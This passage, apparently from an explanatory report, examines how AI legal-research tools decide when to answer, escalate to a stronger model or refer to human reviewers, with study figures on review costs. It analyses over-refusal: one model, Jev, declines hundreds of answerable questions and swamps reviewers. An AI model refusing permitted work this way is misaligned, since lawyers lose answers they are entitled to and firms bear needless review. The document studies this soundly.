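A better signal than stated confidence can therefore reduce the amount of review needed. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), models sorted patients' treatments into successive lines of therapy. Choosing cases for review with an evidence-based score reduced the remaining errors to 5% with 28% less clinician review than choosing by the model's confidence.

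The READY results are less encouraging for law than they look in the table. A 76% target allows nearly a quarter of the results to be wrong, and at an 85% target, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to review. This jump is partly due to the method. Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that beat the target by five points, so an 85% target required 90% reliability. That is the same success rate they assumed for reviewers, and the systems' accepted answers were never that reliable.

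The amount of review also depends heavily on how often reviewers are assumed to be right. Averaged over 31 targets and all 16 systems, the share of cases sent to review was 76.3% if reviewers are right 80% of the time, 53.0% if they are right 90% of the time, and 38.9% if they are always right. Real reviewers may well be right less than 90% of the time on referred cases, which are likely to be harder than average. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which used a different task, clinicians made the right treatment decision only 55% of the time after a deferral.

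READY lets a firm check this assumption by reporting, for each policy, the lowest reviewer success rate at which the policy would still qualify. That rate was 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4, so a firm whose reviewers are right 75% of the time could use the Claude Sonnet 5 policy but not the GPT-5.4 one.

A stricter definition of success also increases the amount of review. When Chatrath and colleagues counted a correct verdict as a failure if the system had made a serious error in reaching it, the average share sent to review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. A law firm would presumably also want to count a correct conclusion as a failure if it cited a superseded statute.

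All of these figures are shares of cases, not amounts of money or time. The clinical test assigned every review the same cost, and nobody timed the reviews.

### Calling a stronger model before a person

A system can also try a stronger model before it escalates to a person. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for when this is worthwhile. If b is the first model's chance of being right, q the stronger model's chance, g the cost of calling it and L the loss from a wrong answer, then the first model should hand over its finished answer when

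b < q − g/L.

Suppose that L is 20, as in the earlier examples, a call to the stronger model costs 0.1, and that model is right 90% of the time. The expected loss from handing over to it is 0.1 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.1, so the first model should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below 89.5%. The loss from asking a person who is always right is 4, so the system should try the stronger model first. If the stronger model is right only 80% of the time on these questions, its expected loss is 4.1, and the system should go straight to the person.

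A stronger model is likely to do worse on the questions the first model hands over than on questions in general. Shaikh tested a small coding model and a larger one on 257 programming tasks. The larger model solved 80.9% of all the tasks, but only 55.7% (54 of 97) of those the small model had failed. A firm should therefore estimate q from questions that the first model would hand over.

Shaikh's system can also hand a task to the larger model before the small model has finished, as soon as the small model's estimated chance of success falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, it handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through. Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.7%, while the two models together generated 2% fewer tokens (pieces of text) than the small model alone. When the system instead waited for the small model to finish every answer, it reached similar accuracy but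 used 41% more tokens than the small model alone. These counts weight tokens from both models equally, but the larger model has more than four times as many parameters, so even early handover probably used much more computation than the small model alone.

Confident errors are the method's main weakness. When Shaikh ran a simulation in which 30% of the failing cases looked like successes to the system, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of cases handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, although just as many cases needed help.

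In legal research, a stronger model may correct a misread case or a badly worded search, but it can't supply a statute that the collection doesn't contain. The decision layer should send a question straight to a person when the collection lacks the necessary evidence, and use the stronger model when the evidence is present but hard to interpret.

### Why rare gaps make caution expensive

Even a small rate of false abstention creates a lot of unnecessary work if gaps are rare, because it applies to nearly every question. In Demir's test of legal citations, nearly a third of the items had no correct authority. Suppose instead that a firm asks 1,000 questions and only 50 lack an authority. That share is an assumption. If the models kept the error rates that Demir measured, the results would be roughly these:

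| Model | Questions declined | Share of those that are real gaps | Wrong picks on the 50 gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 284 | 12% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71 | 44% | 19 |
| pplx-decider | 39 | 56% | 28 |

Jev makes about four fewer wrong picks than Gemini but declines 209 more questions that had a correct authority. This is about 54 unnecessary referrals for each wrong pick avoided. The figure would be about 6 if gaps were as common as in Demir's test, and about 280 if only 1% of questions had a gap.

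The calculation ignores errors on the other 950 questions, and including them would make Jev look worse. Demir's published rates imply that Jev would choose a wrong authority on about 120 of those questions and Gemini on about 95. Jev would then make more wrong citations overall, as well as more unnecessary referrals.

At an assumed 20 minutes per referral, reviewers would spend about 95 hours on Jev's 284 referrals and about 24 hours on Gemini's 71. Using Jev instead of Gemini would save the firm about 60 cents in model fees but add 71 hours of review.

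A firm can make a decision model less cautious by raising the probability of "none" at which the model declines. The firm would have to do this even if the probabilities were perfectly calibrated on the test. Suppose that, in Demir's mix, half of the items given a 50% probability of "none" lack an authority. If only 5% of questions have gaps and nothing else changes, about 10% of the items with that score would lack one. A model using a threshold set on a test with many gaps would therefore decline far too often in practice.

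### Review time, waiting and lost answers

The 20-minute figure is a guess. Measured review times, staffing levels and changes in answer rate from legal, tax or clinical deployments are hard to find. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) gives timings for an academic literature review. One person screened 1,131 records at an average of 1.04 minutes each, while a team spent 1.44 minutes of working time per record. Deciding whether a record belongs in a review is much easier than finding a missing statute, so legal referrals would presumably take far longer.

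Sinha and colleagues come closest to an estimate for legal work. They simulated a system that escalated a document to an attorney when the system's uncertainty passed a threshold. The table shows how many privileged documents would have gone to the other side by mistake.

| Share of documents sent to an attorney | Privileged documents wrongly cleared for release |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% |
| 12.4% | 5.1% |
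| 23.7% | 3.2% |
| 47.9% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 0.4% |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that sending 23.7% of the documents to attorneys would save 76% of attorney hours compared with full manual review, at "comparable" risk. But the error rate would be 3.2%, eight times the 0.4% under full review. The estimated saving is also the share of documents that attorneys didn't read, so it would be smaller if the escalated documents took longer than average to review. Each further increase in review also reduced errors by less. Going from no review to 12.4% cut the error rate by 3.2 points, while going from 23.7% to 47.9% cut it by only 1.5.

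The wait for a review can be a bigger problem than the time the review takes. If a firm asks 100 questions a day, its one full-time reviewer might spend 20 minutes on each question the system refers. At Gemini's rates, the reviewer would get about 7 referrals a day, or a little over two hours of work. At Jev's, the reviewer would get 28, or more than nine hours of work, and would never catch up. An urgent question about an appeal deadline could then wait behind a backlog of unnecessary referrals.

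How much a lost answer matters depends partly on what happens after the system declines. If it escalates the question for review, the lawyer still gets an answer but has to wait, and the firm pays for the review. If it just declines, the lawyer has to repeat the research, or may give up and ask a general chatbot that answers everything. That would be the worst outcome, because the firm would have paid for a cautious system and the lawyer would still get an answer with no check on the evidence.

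### Keeping the threshold up to date

A threshold depends on the model, the collection and the mix of questions, so a firm has to reset it when any of them changes. Chatrath and colleagues set out how much of the testing a firm must repeat after each kind of change:

- If only the target, the review cost or the assumed reviewer success changes, the firm can recalculate the threshold from its saved results.
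- If the definition of a correct answer changes, it can regrade the saved answers, provided that it kept everything the new grading needs.
- If the model, its tools, its documents or the population of questions changes materially, it has to run the whole test again.

A change in the law can require both of the last two steps, because the firm has to correct its answer key and add the new text to the collection. Shaikh's design separates the estimate of success from the costs, so when a price changes, the firm only has to recalculate the threshold.

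Sinha and colleagues recommend recalibrating every month. That could take a lot of work, because READY requires new test cases if a firm adjusts its policy after seeing the results on the old ones. At the rate assumed earlier, 300 new questions would take another 100 hours each month.

Reviewers' replies to escalated questions can supply some labelled examples at little extra cost. But they cover only questions the system declined, so they can't show whether it has started to give more wrong answers. The firm would also need people to check a random sample of the answers that went straight to lawyers. Chatrath and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring but don't specify what should trigger a new test.

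### Who should set the threshold

Vendors have a commercial reason to set the threshold too low. A buyer who tries a product for an afternoon sees every refusal immediately, but may not discover a wrong answer for months, if ever. A lower threshold makes the product look more capable, while the customer bears most of the loss from the extra errors. Demir describes proposed rules in California and Texas that would make this division of responsibility more explicit by placing duties on lawyers and others who sign filings, not on vendors. California's would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas's would require people who sign filings to vouch that their citations, quotations and holdings aren't fabricated.

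A vendor that fears bad publicity could also set the threshold too high, because its customers pay for unnecessary reviews too. How often vendors do either is unknown. But this reasoning supports Demir's view that the lawyer or firm using the tool should choose the threshold, since they know the stakes and bear the consequences of both kinds of mistake.

The firm needs information to choose well, and the vendor is better placed to collect it. Demir wants evaluations to report a tool's rates of wrong picks and false abstentions alongside its accuracy. A vendor could publish both rates at several thresholds, along with the share of test questions that had gaps. A small firm could then adjust the figures to its own work without building a full test.

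Within the firm, the partner responsible for each practice area is probably the best person to set the threshold. A manager of the review queue would be tempted to lower it whenever a backlog builds up. Individual lawyers might do the same when a deadline is close, which is when a wrong answer could do the most damage.

People who represent themselves can't reasonably make this choice, because they have no test results and no reviewers. In a product for the public, the vendor will in practice set the threshold. The vendor should base the threshold on the user's losses, and a refusal should direct the user to help, such as a court self-help centre or a legal aid office.
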